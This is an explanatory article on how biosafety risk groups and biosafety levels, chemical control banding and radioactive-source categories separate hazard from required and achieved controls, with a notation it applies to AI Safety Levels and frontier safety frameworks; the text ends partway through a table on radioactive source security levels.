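# Hazard classes and containment levels in biosafety and AI safety

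## What risk groups and biosafety levels each classify

Biosafety is the practice of protecting people inside and outside a laboratory from the dangerous microbes and toxins handled there. The United States uses two scales for this, each running from 1 to 4. Risk groups (RG1 to RG4) classify microbes by the disease they can cause. Biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4) classify working conditions, meaning the laboratory practices, safety equipment and construction of the room. Ebola virus, for example, is an RG4 agent, and BSL-4 is the standard for the laboratory that handles it. The phrase "a BSL-4 virus" is therefore strictly incorrect, though people readily use it because the two numbers look alike and often match.

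The AI company Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, and labels of this kind are easy to confuse in a similar way. A label can refer to what an AI model is able to do, the safeguards it needs, or the safeguards it has. Distinguishing these meanings requires a few terms from outside software.

### Hazard, exposure, risk and control

A hazard is something that can cause harm. A garden swimming pool is a hazard because its water is deep enough to drown a child, whether or not there is a fence around it. Exposure is contact between the hazard and someone it could hurt, such as a child reaching the water. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in a given use, with given controls, so the same pool poses a higher risk beside a nursery than beside a house full of adults. A control is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a fence, a self-closing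 gate or an adult on watch. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Some always remains because controls can fail, as when people prop gates open.

The fence lowers the risk and leaves the hazard where it was. Filling the deep end with concrete would change the hazard.

Laboratory biosafety uses the same terms. The standard American manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a joint work of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. A chapter of the previous edition, *Biological Risk Assessment*, separates the hazardous characteristics of an agent (a microbe or other infectious thing) from the activities that expose people to it, the likelihood that exposure leads to infection, and the consequences if it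 does. The chapter reports that *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, can infect a person who inhales about ten particles. The bacterium also survives for a long time in the open, which adds to the hazard. Exposure depends partly on how people work. It also reports that a sonic homogenizer, a device that breaks up samples with sound, produces roughly 200 times as much aerosol when a hurried worker runs it with maximum aeration as when a careful one keeps aeration to a minimum, whatever the sample contains. If both workers were handling *Coxiella*, the hazard would be the same, but the hurried worker would face a much higher risk.

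### The four risk groups

In its current guidelines for research with engineered genetic material, NIH (2024) sorts agents into four groups by the disease they cause in healthy adults and by whether medicine can prevent or treat it. ASPR's *Risk Groups*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, adds a rating of the danger to the individual and to the community. Put together, the groups look like this:

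| Group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Individual risk | Community risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG1 | None known | Not applicable | None or little | None or little | *Bacillus subtilis* strains that form no spores |
| RG2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Moderate | Low | Measles, dengue and hepatitis B viruses |
| RG3 | Serious or lethal | Sometimes available | High | Low | Tuberculosis bacterium, HIV, yellow fever virus |
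| RG4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available | High | High | Ebola, Marburg and Lassa viruses |

Despite its name, a risk group is a grade of hazard. ASPR describes the groups as classes of "relative hazard", and NIH heads its list of agents a classification "on the basis of hazard". The grade does not depend on what anyone plans to do with the agent, in what quantity or in what room. It often applies to a specific strain. Yellow fever virus is in RG3, but the weakened 17D strain that manufacturers use for the vaccine is in RG2. An unlisted agent is not automatically in RG1. *National Institutes of Health Risk Group*, an older copy of NIH's list, already required an assessment of any unlisted agent based on its known properties and its relatives.

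However, a microbe's risk group depends on the medicine people currently have as well as on what the microbe can do. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, yet NIH places every strain of the virus in RG2, probably because vaccination prevents the disease even after a bite. A vaccine is a control, so on a strict reading of "hazard" it should not count. Because it does count in practice, a new drug could in principle move an agent to a lower risk group without any change in the agent. NIH is fairly open about this in its draft of a new biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), released in August, which lists the properties behind a risk group under two headings. "Pathogen characteristics" include severity, fatality rate, infectious dose and rate of transmission. "Population impacts" include existing immunity, available countermeasures and the burden on health care, which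 are facts about people and hospitals.

Transmission is the least consistent part of the scheme. NIH's short definitions omit it, but the World Health Organization (WHO) made it central in its 2004 definitions, which BMBL prints beside NIH's. Under the WHO definitions, an RG3 agent does not ordinarily spread from one infected person to another, and an RG4 agent readily does. NIH's own RG3 list conflicts with that distinction, and with the "low" in the community column above, because it includes the 1918 influenza virus, the SARS coronavirus and the tuberculosis bacterium, all of which spread between people through the air. The NIH list seems to separate RG3 from RG4 mainly by whether treatment is available.

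NIH also bases the groups on risk to a healthy adult and does not account for pregnancy, a weakened immune system or existing illness, so a laboratory has to consider these for its own staff.

### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level is a bundle. NIH describes each level as a combination of laboratory practices and techniques, safety equipment, and facilities, suited both to the agents in use and to the activity. A handout for laboratory staff, Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels*, lists the main features of each level. Sorted by NIH's categories, they come out roughly as follows:

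| Level | Practices | Safety equipment | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Controlled access; rules for needles and blades | Protective clothing | Bench, hand-washing sink, steam sterilizer |
| BSL-2 | As BSL-1 | Adds a physical containment device, typically a ventilated cabinet | As BSL-1 |
| BSL-3 | As BSL-2; a shower on leaving if the risk assessment calls for it | As BSL-2; powered respirators if the assessment calls for them | Adds self-closing double doors, sealed gaps around pipes and cables, and a room that staff can make airtight to disinfect; filters on exhaust air and treatment of waste water if the assessment calls for them |
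| BSL-4 | Chemical shower and personal shower on leaving | Positive-pressure suits | Airtight room, filters on incoming and outgoing air, treatment of waste water |

The table leaves out much, notably training, which Virginia Tech counts as part of the level. Most of what BSL-3 and BSL-4 add concerns air. According to BMBL, the accidents that people notice (needle sticks, splashes, bites, and swallowing material while pipetting by mouth) account for less than 20 percent of reported laboratory infections. Specialists suspect aerosols in many of the others, where the only known risk factor was working with or near the agent. BSL-3 and BSL-4 therefore emphasize directional airflow, which draws air into the laboratory and away from the rest of the building.

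NIH also recognizes biological containment, in which researchers choose or design a host organism or a vector (the carrier that takes genetic material into a cell) that survives poorly outside the laboratory. Biological containment complements the physical measures, and NIH categorizes the two separately so that it can specify combinations of them.

None of these features describes a microbe. Virginia Tech tells its staff that a biosafety level is not a synonym for the organism. WHO, in a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, blamed earlier editions for the "misconception" that an agent's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. Those editions had paired risk groups with biosafety levels as a starting point, but readers treated the pairing as a rule.

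### Where the two lists came from

Hazard classes are older than biosafety levels. By 1974 the CDC had published a *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* ("etiologic" means disease-causing), which divided human pathogens into four classes by how they spread and how severe a disease they caused. A fifth class held foreign animal diseases that the government wanted to keep out of the country. The booklet already linked the classes to increasing degrees of containment.

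In 1976 NIH issued its first guidelines for recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers splice together from different sources. A list of known pathogens was of limited use for this work because nobody could confidently predict how a harmless gut bacterium would behave when carrying foreign DNA. NIH set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and assigned them to types of experiment. The first BMBL, published in 1984, set out four biosafety levels for work with infectious agents generally and recommended levels for particular agents.

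NIH now maintains the hazard list. In a 1996 Federal Register notice, NIH wrote that a regional association of biosafety professionals had asked it in 1993 to update its classification of microorganisms and had submitted a list that used the CDC's definitions of risk groups.

This arrangement may not last, because NIH intends to replace its current guidelines with a policy now in draft. The draft calls risk groups and biosafety levels "related but not equivalent" and relies on BMBL for the content of the levels. It would move NIH's lists of agents by risk group into supplementary material. NIH also asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for assessment, particularly for agents that researchers are modifying genetically. Comments close on 19 October 2026, and NIH (2026) planned in its June slides to publish the final policy this fall.

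### A notation for hazard, work and controls

The phrase "BSL-3" has two uses even among people who never confuse it with RG3. A safety committee that approves an experiment "at BSL-3" is stating what the work needs. A sign on a door that reads "BSL-3" is a claim about what the room provides. Four letters keep these uses apart:

- H is the hazard class of the agent.
- W is the work: what people do with the agent, in what amount, by what procedure.
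- R is the set of controls that the work requires.
- A is the set of controls actually achieved, in place and working.

The requirement depends on the agent and the work, so R = f(H, W), where f is a procedure carried out by people, not a formula. Under the current guidelines, an investigator starts with the containment level suggested by the agent's risk group, then keeps, raises or lowers it depending on how the experiment will handle the agent. A committee at the institution must approve the result for most of the riskier experiments. The same agent can therefore require different levels for different experiments. NIH acknowledges that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process", so two competent committees could reach different values of R from the same H and W.

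R and A each have several parts, one for every category of control. Work may proceed if A meets R in every category:

A(practices) ≥ R(practices), A(equipment) ≥ R(equipment), A(facility) ≥ R(facility), and so on.

A laboratory must meet every requirement in R. NIH's draft gives the case of a respiratory virus in a BSL-2 laboratory, where staff may need extra respiratory protection on top of the usual BSL-2 equipment. If R includes respirators and the laboratory has none, better doors do not make up for it. NIH's current guidelines do permit some substitution, with a table of alternative combinations of physical and biological safeguards. So f can return more than one acceptable R, but a laboratory still has to satisfy one of them in full.

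A can also fall while everything else stays the same, as when the latch on the pool fence breaks. BMBL warns that faulty safety equipment is itself hazardous, especially when the user does not know about the fault, and that directional airflow lasts only as long as someone maintains the ventilation. Exceeding R also has drawbacks. BMBL notes that needlessly strict safeguards add expense and little safety, and may lead staff to work around them.

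### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most of those discussed here are large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text and can write, program and carry out tasks with other software. A model's weights are the numbers, commonly many billions of them, that training produces. A developer stores and runs them as "the model", and a thief who copies them can run it on other machines without the developer's supervision.

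Developers therefore use two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards control how people use the model. They include training it to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, monitoring for misuse, and vetting users before giving them access to sensitive functions. Security safeguards protect the weights against theft and tampering, for example by limiting which employees can access them. A model may have strong safeguards of one kind and weak ones of the other, so A has more than one part here too.

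A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. In the notation, the threshold is a cutoff on H. W becomes the context of use, which includes what people do with the model, who they are, and how much access they have. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and it is an attempt to write down f in advance. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced the AI Safety Levels.

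## How one pathogen comes to need different containment for different work

In the United States, a laboratory chooses a biosafety level by starting with the agent's risk group and assessing the risk of the particular work it plans to do. HIV is an RG3 agent, but a hospital technician who tests patients' blood for it needs BSL-2, while a researcher who grows it in large volumes needs BSL-3. In the notation above, H is the same for both but W differs, so R differs too.

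### From the risk group to the biosafety level

The assessment starts with the agent's risk group, which ASPR calls the "primary, but not only, consideration". For an RG3 agent, the assessor provisionally chooses BSL-3.

The assessor then looks at the agent more closely. Stony Brook University asks its researchers to consider how the infection spreads, how small a dose can cause it, which species the agent infects and what its genes are like. Some of these facts already went into the risk group, but they are worth reviewing because one entry on an official list can cover a whole family of microbes and because the lists go out of date. For example, in its *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Assessment and Containment*, from about 2005, NIH answered a question about the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak by saying that its list had coronaviruses in RG2. A laboratory that took its containment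 straight from the list would have grown the SARS virus at BSL-2. NIH has since moved the virus to RG3.

The next consideration is the procedure, where the main concern is usually aerosols. One example is *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis. According to CDC's *Agent Summary Statements*, the part of BMBL that covers individual pathogens, almost all the microbiologists known to have caught it at work had handled samples on an open bench. Half of those infected died, compared with 12 to 15 percent of patients in the general population. CDC recommends BSL-2 for ordinary cultures of the bacterium, always inside a ventilated cabinet, and BSL-3 practices for work likely to produce droplets or aerosols.

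Working with a larger volume or higher concentration of a pathogen can require more containment because an accident could expose a worker to a larger dose. A culture can contain vastly more organisms than the patient's specimen it was grown from. CDC recommends BSL-2 for the small cultures of the typhoid bacterium needed for diagnosis, and BSL-3 practices and equipment for production quantities.

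Animals can bite and scratch, and they can breathe out or excrete the agent, so work with them has its own scale of animal biosafety levels, ABSL-1 to ABSL-4. The hazard depends heavily on the species. Monkeys with tuberculosis have infected people, but guinea pigs and mice do not cough out the fine droplets that carry the disease, so CDC considers them less hazardous. Their soiled litter can still put bacteria into the air.

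The assessor also has to consider the staff. ASPR lists workers' health and training among the factors that affect the containment level, and health can include vaccination. For monkeypox virus, CDC advises a BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices if the people doing the work are vaccinated. Even a well-chosen level can fail if staff are poorly trained. CDC cites an episode in which mishandling of a sample meant to test laboratories' proficiency exposed 916 laboratory workers to a vaccine strain of *Brucella* that can make people ill. Students have also caught typhoid in teaching laboratories. Beginners cannot be expected to maintain the containment, so CDC recommends reducing the hazard there by using a strain that does not cause disease.

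The assessor then picks a level and any extra precautions. Michigan State University slides on the sixth edition of BMBL mention a common aid for this judgement, a table of probability against consequences. The answer often falls between two levels. CDC often recommends "BSL-2 with BSL-3 practices", which means that R(facility) is 2 and R(practices) is 3. Some laboratories call this BSL-2+. The term "BSL-3+" is also common, but NIH points out that neither its own guidelines nor BMBL defines it. A committee that uses the term might mean BSL-3 with respirators, with filters on the exhaust air or with a shower on leaving. The US Department of Agriculture has a defined variant, BSL-3Ag, which adds almost all the features of a BSL-4 facility to protect the environment outside.

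After a containment level is chosen, Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* tells laboratory directors to check the staff's skills and the condition of the safety equipment, and to revisit the risk assessment when procedures or equipment change.

### Five examples from the American manual

The table gives CDC's recommendations for five agents or groups of agents. CDC describes these recommendations as a starting point for a laboratory's own assessment, because they cannot fully account for the size of a sample, a more virulent strain or drug resistance.

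| Agent | Work | Level |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Blood-contaminated specimens, body fluids and tissues | BSL-2 |
| HIV | Growing research-scale quantities; manipulating concentrated virus; procedures that may produce droplets or aerosols | BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices |
| HIV | Large volumes; preparing concentrated virus | BSL-3 |
| *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax) | First culture from a patient's specimen | BSL-2 |
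| *Bacillus anthracis* | Infected laboratory rodents | ABSL-2 |
| *Bacillus anthracis* | Powders and other samples from contaminated places; production quantities; high concentrations; work likely to produce aerosols | BSL-3 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Patients' specimens, if the work makes no aerosol | BSL-2 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Growing or manipulating cultures | BSL-3 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Rodents with normal immunity, infected other than through the air | ABSL-2 laboratory with ABSL-3 practices |
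| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Rodents infected through the air | ABSL-3 |
| SARS and MERS coronaviruses | Blood, urine and respiratory specimens in clinical laboratories | BSL-2 |
| SARS and MERS coronaviruses | Manipulating untreated specimens | BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices |
| SARS and MERS coronaviruses | Growing the virus in cell culture | BSL-3 |
| Hantaviruses | Blood serum from patients | BSL-2 |
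| Hantaviruses | Serum or tissue from rodents that may be infected | BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices |
| Hantaviruses | Growing and purifying the virus in cell culture | BSL-3 |
| Hantaviruses | Infecting rodents of a species known not to excrete the virus | ABSL-2 |
| Hantaviruses | Inoculating rodents of a species that can carry a chronic infection | ABSL-4 |

HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium are both in RG3, but work with ordinary specimens of either requires only BSL-2, for different reasons. HIV reaches laboratory workers mainly through infected blood, and nobody knows whether it can infect anyone through the airways. By 2013, American surveillance had confirmed 58 cases of health workers who caught HIV on the job. Twenty of them worked in laboratories, and CDC reports only one who was injured by a needle while handling a culture of the virus. The sealed rooms and directed airflow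 of BSL-3 would do little to prevent needle injuries. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, and fewer than ten bacteria can start an infection, so BSL-2 applies only while the work produces no aerosol.

The second and third rows for HIV can overlap. The CDC puts "preparation" of concentrated virus at BSL-3 and "manipulating" concentrated preparations at BSL-2 with BSL-3 practices. A researcher who concentrates a small batch and then experiments on it could reasonably put the work in either row.

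Anthrax is the opposite case. NIH puts the bacterium in RG2, but much of the work in the table needs BSL-3 because breathing in the spores is much more dangerous than touching them. Without treatment, anthrax of the skin kills about 20 percent of patients and inhaled anthrax kills 80 percent or more. A dry powder is therefore far more worrying than a swab from a sore, even if both contain the same organism. The level can also change during a test. A technician may start a culture from a patient's specimen at BSL-2, but as soon as anyone suspects anthrax, CDC recommends BSL-3 practices for the rest of the analysis, even though neither the bacterium nor the technique has changed.

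Hantaviruses, which can cause fatal lung or kidney disease, are probably the clearest example of the containment level depending on the work and hardly on the agent. George Washington University treats them as RG3. Work with them spans levels 2 to 4, although the 4 is on the animal scale. Rodents carry them in nature and shed them in urine, and people breathe in the contaminated droplets or dust. An infected rodent of a suitable species is a continuing source of virus, so work with it requires ABSL-4. ABSL-2 is enough when the infected animal belongs to a species known not to excrete the virus.

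For coronaviruses, the containment level depends on whether staff are testing a specimen or growing the virus. Workers in research laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in 2003 and 2004, each time after a departure from protocol or established practice. CDC knows of no infection from routine handling of SARS or MERS diagnostic specimens. That supports the lower level for diagnosis, but CDC cautions that the risk to laboratory staff is not fully understood.

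SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has no entry in the sixth edition because the text had already been through final clearance when the pandemic began. CDC refers readers to its website instead. In 2020 the European Commission made a similar distinction for the virus, allowing laboratories to use level 2 procedures for diagnostic work that did not grow it but requiring level 3 for work that did.

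### Work that always needs the same level

For a few agents, the assessor cannot choose the containment level. CDC requires BSL-4 for all work with Hendra and Nipah viruses, which cause severe disease of the brain and lungs, and ABSL-4 for any work with infected animals. Even a diagnostic specimen must move to BSL-4 once someone suspects either virus. CDC knows of no laboratory infection with these viruses, but it requires this containment because the risk to workers is unknown and an escape could harm livestock. It allows lower containment where knowledge of the risk improves. For example, work with Cedar virus, a milder relative, in a new animal model requires ABSL-3 until researchers have shown that the virus causes no observable illness in that model. ABSL-2 is then acceptable after a risk assessment.

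Research with the smallpox virus is restricted even more tightly, to two laboratories in the world: the CDC's in Atlanta and a Russian state centre in Koltsovo. Both must do this work at level 4.

NIH's guidelines on engineered genetic material likewise require BSL-4 for any experiment that puts such material into an RG4 agent. For RG2 and RG3 agents, the guidelines set BSL-2 and BSL-3 as the usual levels but allow exceptions. Researchers who move DNA from an RG4 agent into a harmless microbe must also work at BSL-4 until they show that the DNA is an irreversibly defective part of the agent's genome, after which they may work at BSL-2.

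Some work involving an RG4 agent can be done below BSL-4. Herpes B virus, which macaque monkeys carry, is on NIH's RG4 list and kills about 80 percent of infected people who go untreated. CDC recommends BSL-4 for growing it. But many laboratories use macaque blood and tissue that may contain the virus, and for that work CDC accepts BSL-2 with suitable protective equipment. A laboratory would use BSL-3 practices for a specimen sent to it because someone suspected the virus.

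How binding this guidance is depends on the document. In the foreword to BMBL, CDC calls the manual advisory but recognizes that some people use it as a regulation. Other rules give the manual force. New York State's safety standards for clinical laboratories are consistent with BMBL, according to Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory. A laboratory must also register with the government before it can possess anthrax, Nipah virus or the SARS virus, which are on the federal list of "select agents".

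### Where the group number sets the containment

European law, by contrast, ties containment to the agent's classification. Directive 2000/54/EC, the European Union's law on protecting workers from biological agents, sorts agents into four groups and sets a minimum containment level with the same number for groups 2, 3 and 4. The United Kingdom has kept this arrangement. Its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes the official classification, which employers must take into account. According to HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026), the four containment levels in British regulations correspond to Hazard Groups 1 to 4, so a laboratory handles a Hazard Group 2 agent at Containment Level 2. A risk assessment can add to the standard measures, but going below them requires a recognized reason.

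HSE puts an asterisk beside certain Hazard Group 3 agents that do not normally infect people through the air. A laboratory working with these agents may leave out some of the physical measures of Containment Level 3, depending on the activity and the quantity. Supervision and training must still meet the Level 3 standard, so the laboratory does not drop to Level 2. HSE makes a similar allowance for blood tests and other diagnostic work that may involve blood-borne viruses, provided nobody grows or concentrates the viruses. A laboratory can also treat a weakened strain as a new agent and give it a lower group, but in most cases it must first agree with HSE that the risk assessment is good enough.

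In practice the two systems often require similar containment. Both, for example, allow lighter containment for diagnostic work with blood-borne viruses. But they differ in what a laboratory has to justify. An American laboratory starts from the pathogen's risk group and argues for a containment level, which its own institution's committee can usually approve. A British laboratory starts with a minimum level set by the hazard group (R ≥ H in the notation above) and has to find an exception if it wants a lower one.

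This lets anyone look up the minimum, including a small laboratory with no biosafety specialist, and lets an inspector check it without redoing the risk assessment. It also makes caution the default when knowledge is incomplete. HSE tells laboratories not to assume that an unlisted agent is harmless, and to choose the higher group when in doubt between two. Any unlisted virus isolated from a human goes into at least Hazard Group 2 until there is evidence that it is unlikely to cause disease.

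A fixed minimum also protects workers when people confidently misjudge a risk. In 1997 a research assistant at the Yerkes Primate Center in the United States died of herpes B virus after being splashed while moving a caged macaque, a job that people then considered low-risk. I would not put too much weight on this case as an argument for fixed levels, though.

 

CDC reports that barrier precautions and prompt first aid were missing in all five deaths from the virus over three decades. Raising the containment level is not the obvious way to correct a lack of protective equipment such as goggles.

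The main drawback of the link is that one number has to both classify the agent and set its containment. The asterisks exist because a group reflects how severe a disease is and how well medicine can deal with it, but gives too little information about how the agent could reach a laboratory worker. The exceptions take account of the route of infection, the activity and the quantity, which an American assessor considers from the beginning.

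Because an agent's hazard group sets its default containment level, a decision about the group changes the rules for everyone who works with the agent. In the edition that took effect on 24 March 2026, HSE placed SARS-CoV-2 in Hazard Group 2, so the default for growing the virus is now Containment Level 2, whatever the experiment. Yet HSE defines Hazard Group 2 agents as unlikely to spread to the community, which fits SARS-CoV-2 poorly. Its advisory committee presumably gave more weight to vaccines and treatment. The same edition puts poliovirus types 1 and 3 in Hazard Group 3, although polio has an effective vaccine. A plausible reason is that an escape would matter more now that the disease has nearly disappeared. Since the group determines the default containment, a committee has good reason to consider what containment it wants before it chooses the group.

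Too much containment can cause harm as well as cost money. The CDC warns people who work with macaques that protective equipment that obscures their vision may increase the risk of bites and needle injuries.

### Why the World Health Organization dropped the numbered levels

WHO tried to end the confusion by dropping one of the two scales, BSL-1 to BSL-4, from the fourth edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, published in December 2020. The manual instead sets core requirements for all laboratories, heightened control measures for work assessed as higher risk, and maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work.

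The new scheme has no numbers to match, largely because readers of earlier editions had matched a pathogen's hazard class to the containment level with the same number and skipped the assessment. A laboratory now has to consider how likely the planned work is to cause an infection and how bad the consequences would be, then choose suitable measures.

WHO also wanted measures that were proportionate to the risk and that laboratories could sustain with local resources. Numbered levels tend to come with a full set of controls, but elaborate ventilation is of little use to a laboratory that cannot afford to maintain it. A laboratory following the new manual can add the particular control its work needs.

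Without the levels, people lose a shorthand. An architect, a funder or a visiting scientist who hears "BSL-3" knows roughly what to expect of a room, while "heightened control measures" could refer to many different combinations. CDC and NIH kept the four levels in the sixth edition of BMBL, issued the same year, but relied on what CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment", in which a laboratory assesses the specific procedure it will carry out.

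## Hazard classes and control levels for chemicals, radioactive sources and nuclear material

An American biosafety committee uses its judgement to decide what containment an experiment needs. A small firm that mixes cleaning products has no such committee, and often no official exposure limit to work towards, since most chemicals in commerce lack one, according to NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace safety. Britain's HSE, which also keeps the hazard groups for pathogens, addressed the problem with a lookup table called COSHH (Control of Substances Hazardous to Health) Essentials. It developed the tool in 1998, particularly for small and medium-sized employers (Vaughan and Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah, 2017). Experts worked out in advance which controls each hazard calls for, so employers can look them up.

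The rules for radioactive and nuclear material also set that step in advance. They differ in how much someone must know about the work to apply them, and the rule for nuclear material requires very little such knowledge.

### Control banding for chemicals

Control banding means sorting substances and their uses into broad bands, then reading off a standard set of controls for each combination. The employer starts with the hazard statements on the supplier's label. HSE's technical guide to the scheme, *COSHH essentials*, divides these statements into five hazard groups, A to E. "Harmful if swallowed" puts a substance in Group B, "toxic if swallowed" in Group C, and "fatal if swallowed" in Group D. Group E is mainly for substances that may cause cancer, genetic defects or asthma.

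For each of Groups A to D, HSE chose a range of airborne concentrations that it judges to be adequate control. The limits fall tenfold from one group to the next, so for dust the range is 1 to 10 milligrams per cubic metre in Group A and 0.1 to 1 in Group B.

The employer then specifies how much of the substance is used (grams, kilograms or tonnes for a solid) and how easily it gets into the air. For a solid, that means dustiness, which is low for pellets that don't break up, medium for crystals and high for a fine, light powder. For a liquid, it means volatility at the working temperature, so heating a solvent can move it into a higher volatility band.

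There are four control approaches:

1. Good general ventilation and good working practices.
2. Local exhaust ventilation, such as a hood that draws air away from the work. HSE assumes that this cuts exposure tenfold.
3. Containment, in which the process is inside an enclosure. HSE assumes a hundredfold cut.
4. Expert advice on special controls.

The rule is to take the first approach on this list that brings the predicted exposure within or below the range for the hazard group. HSE works through the example of a solid in Group B, for which the range is 0.1 to 1 milligram of dust per cubic metre. If the solid is crystalline, the predictions in milligrams per cubic metre are:

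| Amount | General ventilation | Local exhaust ventilation | Containment | Approach needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grams | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 1 |
| Kilograms | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 2 |
| Tonnes | Above 10 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 3 |

A laboratory that weighs out a few grams of a chemical can work in a well-ventilated room, while a factory that handles tonnes of it has to enclose the process, even though the containers carry the same label. In the notation used for pathogens, H stays at B while W raises R from 1 to 3.

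HSE's full lookup table shows how far the answer can move for the other groups. These are its entries for crystals, with a column for pellets added:

| Hazard group | Grams of crystals | Kilograms of crystals | Tonnes of crystals | Tonnes of pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A Group C substance can need any of the four approaches, depending on the amount used and how dusty it is. A factory that buys tonnes of it needs a specialist if it comes as crystals but only an extractor hood if it comes as pellets, although the substance is equally toxic in both forms. A Group E substance always needs approach 4, whatever the amount or dustiness. According to HSE, nobody can confidently identify an exposure without significant risk for Group E health effects, so there is no range to aim for.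 CDC requires BSL-4 for all work with Nipah virus on a similar basis. But approach 4 only sends the employer to a specialist, who will presumably still ask about the amount and dustiness.

The table covers only inhalation. HSE has a separate Group S, with its own control measures, for substances that harm the skin or eyes or pass through the skin. A substance can be in both Group S and one of the lettered groups above, so both H and R have more than one part. HSE's online version of the tool also lowers the control approach by one step, from 3 to 2 or from 2 to 1, for a task that takes less than 15 minutes a day. This is partly because the dose over the day is smaller, and partly because HSE's advisers thought strict controls less reasonable to demand for a brief job, so the rule reflects cost as well as danger.

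Tests of how well the bands protect people have had mixed results. ISHN's *NIOSH answers FAQs about Control banding*, an article in the safety trade press, describes a German government test that compared predicted exposures with about 1,000 measurements from 18 industrial applications. Workers' exposures were within or below the predicted range for solids and for liquids in litre quantities, but sometimes above it for small amounts of solvent-based products such as paint and glue. An American study of a related International Labour Organization toolkit, also cited in the article, found small safety margins in the bands that included the most potent chemicals. It also found high exposures among workers cleaning metal parts in solvent vapour, despite local exhaust ventilation.

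HSE has corrected the scheme in places. For example, its experts first assigned approach 1 to a medium amount of a highly volatile Group A liquid, but validation tests showed that this use needed approach 2. There is less evidence for high exposures. *Evaluation of the exposure prediction component of Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Essentials* (2020) compared 757 measured exposures with the predictions, but most were low-level exposures to vapour, and its findings are limited to those.

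On this evidence, the bands are a reasonable first guess for dusts and for solvents used in litre quantities, but a weaker one for the chemicals where a mistake would be most serious. The metal-cleaning result could mean that the toolkit recommended too little control, or that the hoods fell well short of the tenfold reduction the scheme assumes. A lookup table can only specify the control required, so someone still has to measure the air to find out what the hood achieves.

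### Laboratories for unsealed radioactive material

Workers in laboratories that handle radioactive liquids and powders can breathe in or swallow the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety and safeguards, used to grade these laboratories by the radiotoxicity of the isotope, the activity of the sample and the type of operation. Radiotoxicity is how much harm an isotope does once it is inside the body. The scheme sorted isotopes into groups by this measure, with plutonium-239 among the most toxic and tritium among the least. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second.

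The European Nuclear Society's online glossary, in its entry for *isotope laboratory*, gives a later form of the grading, based on the IAEA's recommendations. It expresses activity as a multiple of the isotope's "free limit", a threshold in radiation-protection law that is lower for more toxic isotopes. Type C laboratories may handle up to 100 times the limit, type B up to 100,000 times, and type A more than that.

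The type of operation enters as a factor that raises or lowers the amount a laboratory may handle. The factors usually quoted for the IAEA scheme are 100 for storage, 1 for ordinary chemical work and 0.01 for dry and dusty work. Dividing the sample's multiple of the free limit by the factor gives the number to compare with the thresholds. Take a jar of powder with an activity 5,000 times the limit for its isotope:

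| Operation | Calculation | Result | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in a closed container | 5,000 ÷ 100 | 50 | Type C |
| Ordinary chemical work | 5,000 ÷ 1 | 5,000 | Type B |
| Dry, dusty work such as grinding | 5,000 ÷ 0.01 | 500,000 | Type A |

The same jar can need the simplest laboratory while it sits on a shelf and the most elaborate one when somebody grinds its contents. The factors for storage and for dusty work differ by 10,000 times, while type B covers only a thousandfold range of activity, so changing the operation alone can move a sample across two boundaries. Of the four designs, this is probably the closest to laboratory biosafety, where the main question about a procedure is also how much of the material it puts into the air, but the IAEA scheme differs in assigning the procedure a numerical factor.

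### Categories and security levels for radioactive sources

Many radioactive sources are sealed in a capsule. Hospitals use them to treat cancer and irradiate blood, and industry uses them to inspect welds and measure the rock around oil wells. The material stays in the capsule in normal use, so much of the concern is that someone will lose or steal a source. The IAEA uses two scales for sealed sources, a category from 1 to 5 for the source and a security level from A to C for its protection.

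A radioactive source's category depends mainly on its activity divided by a danger value, D. IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) defines D as the activity of a particular isotope that could cause severe injury if the source were out of control. The definition covers both a bare source near people and dispersed material. A typical blood irradiator contains 260 terabecquerels of caesium-137 (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second). D for caesium-137 is 0.1 terabecquerels, so the ratio is 2,600, which puts the irradiator in Category 1. A few minutes near an unshielded Category 1 source may be fatal.

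The IAEA's 2019 guidance on securing radioactive material then links the categories to security levels by default:

| Category | Activity ÷ D | Typical source | Default security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Blood irradiator | A |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Source for inspecting welds | B |
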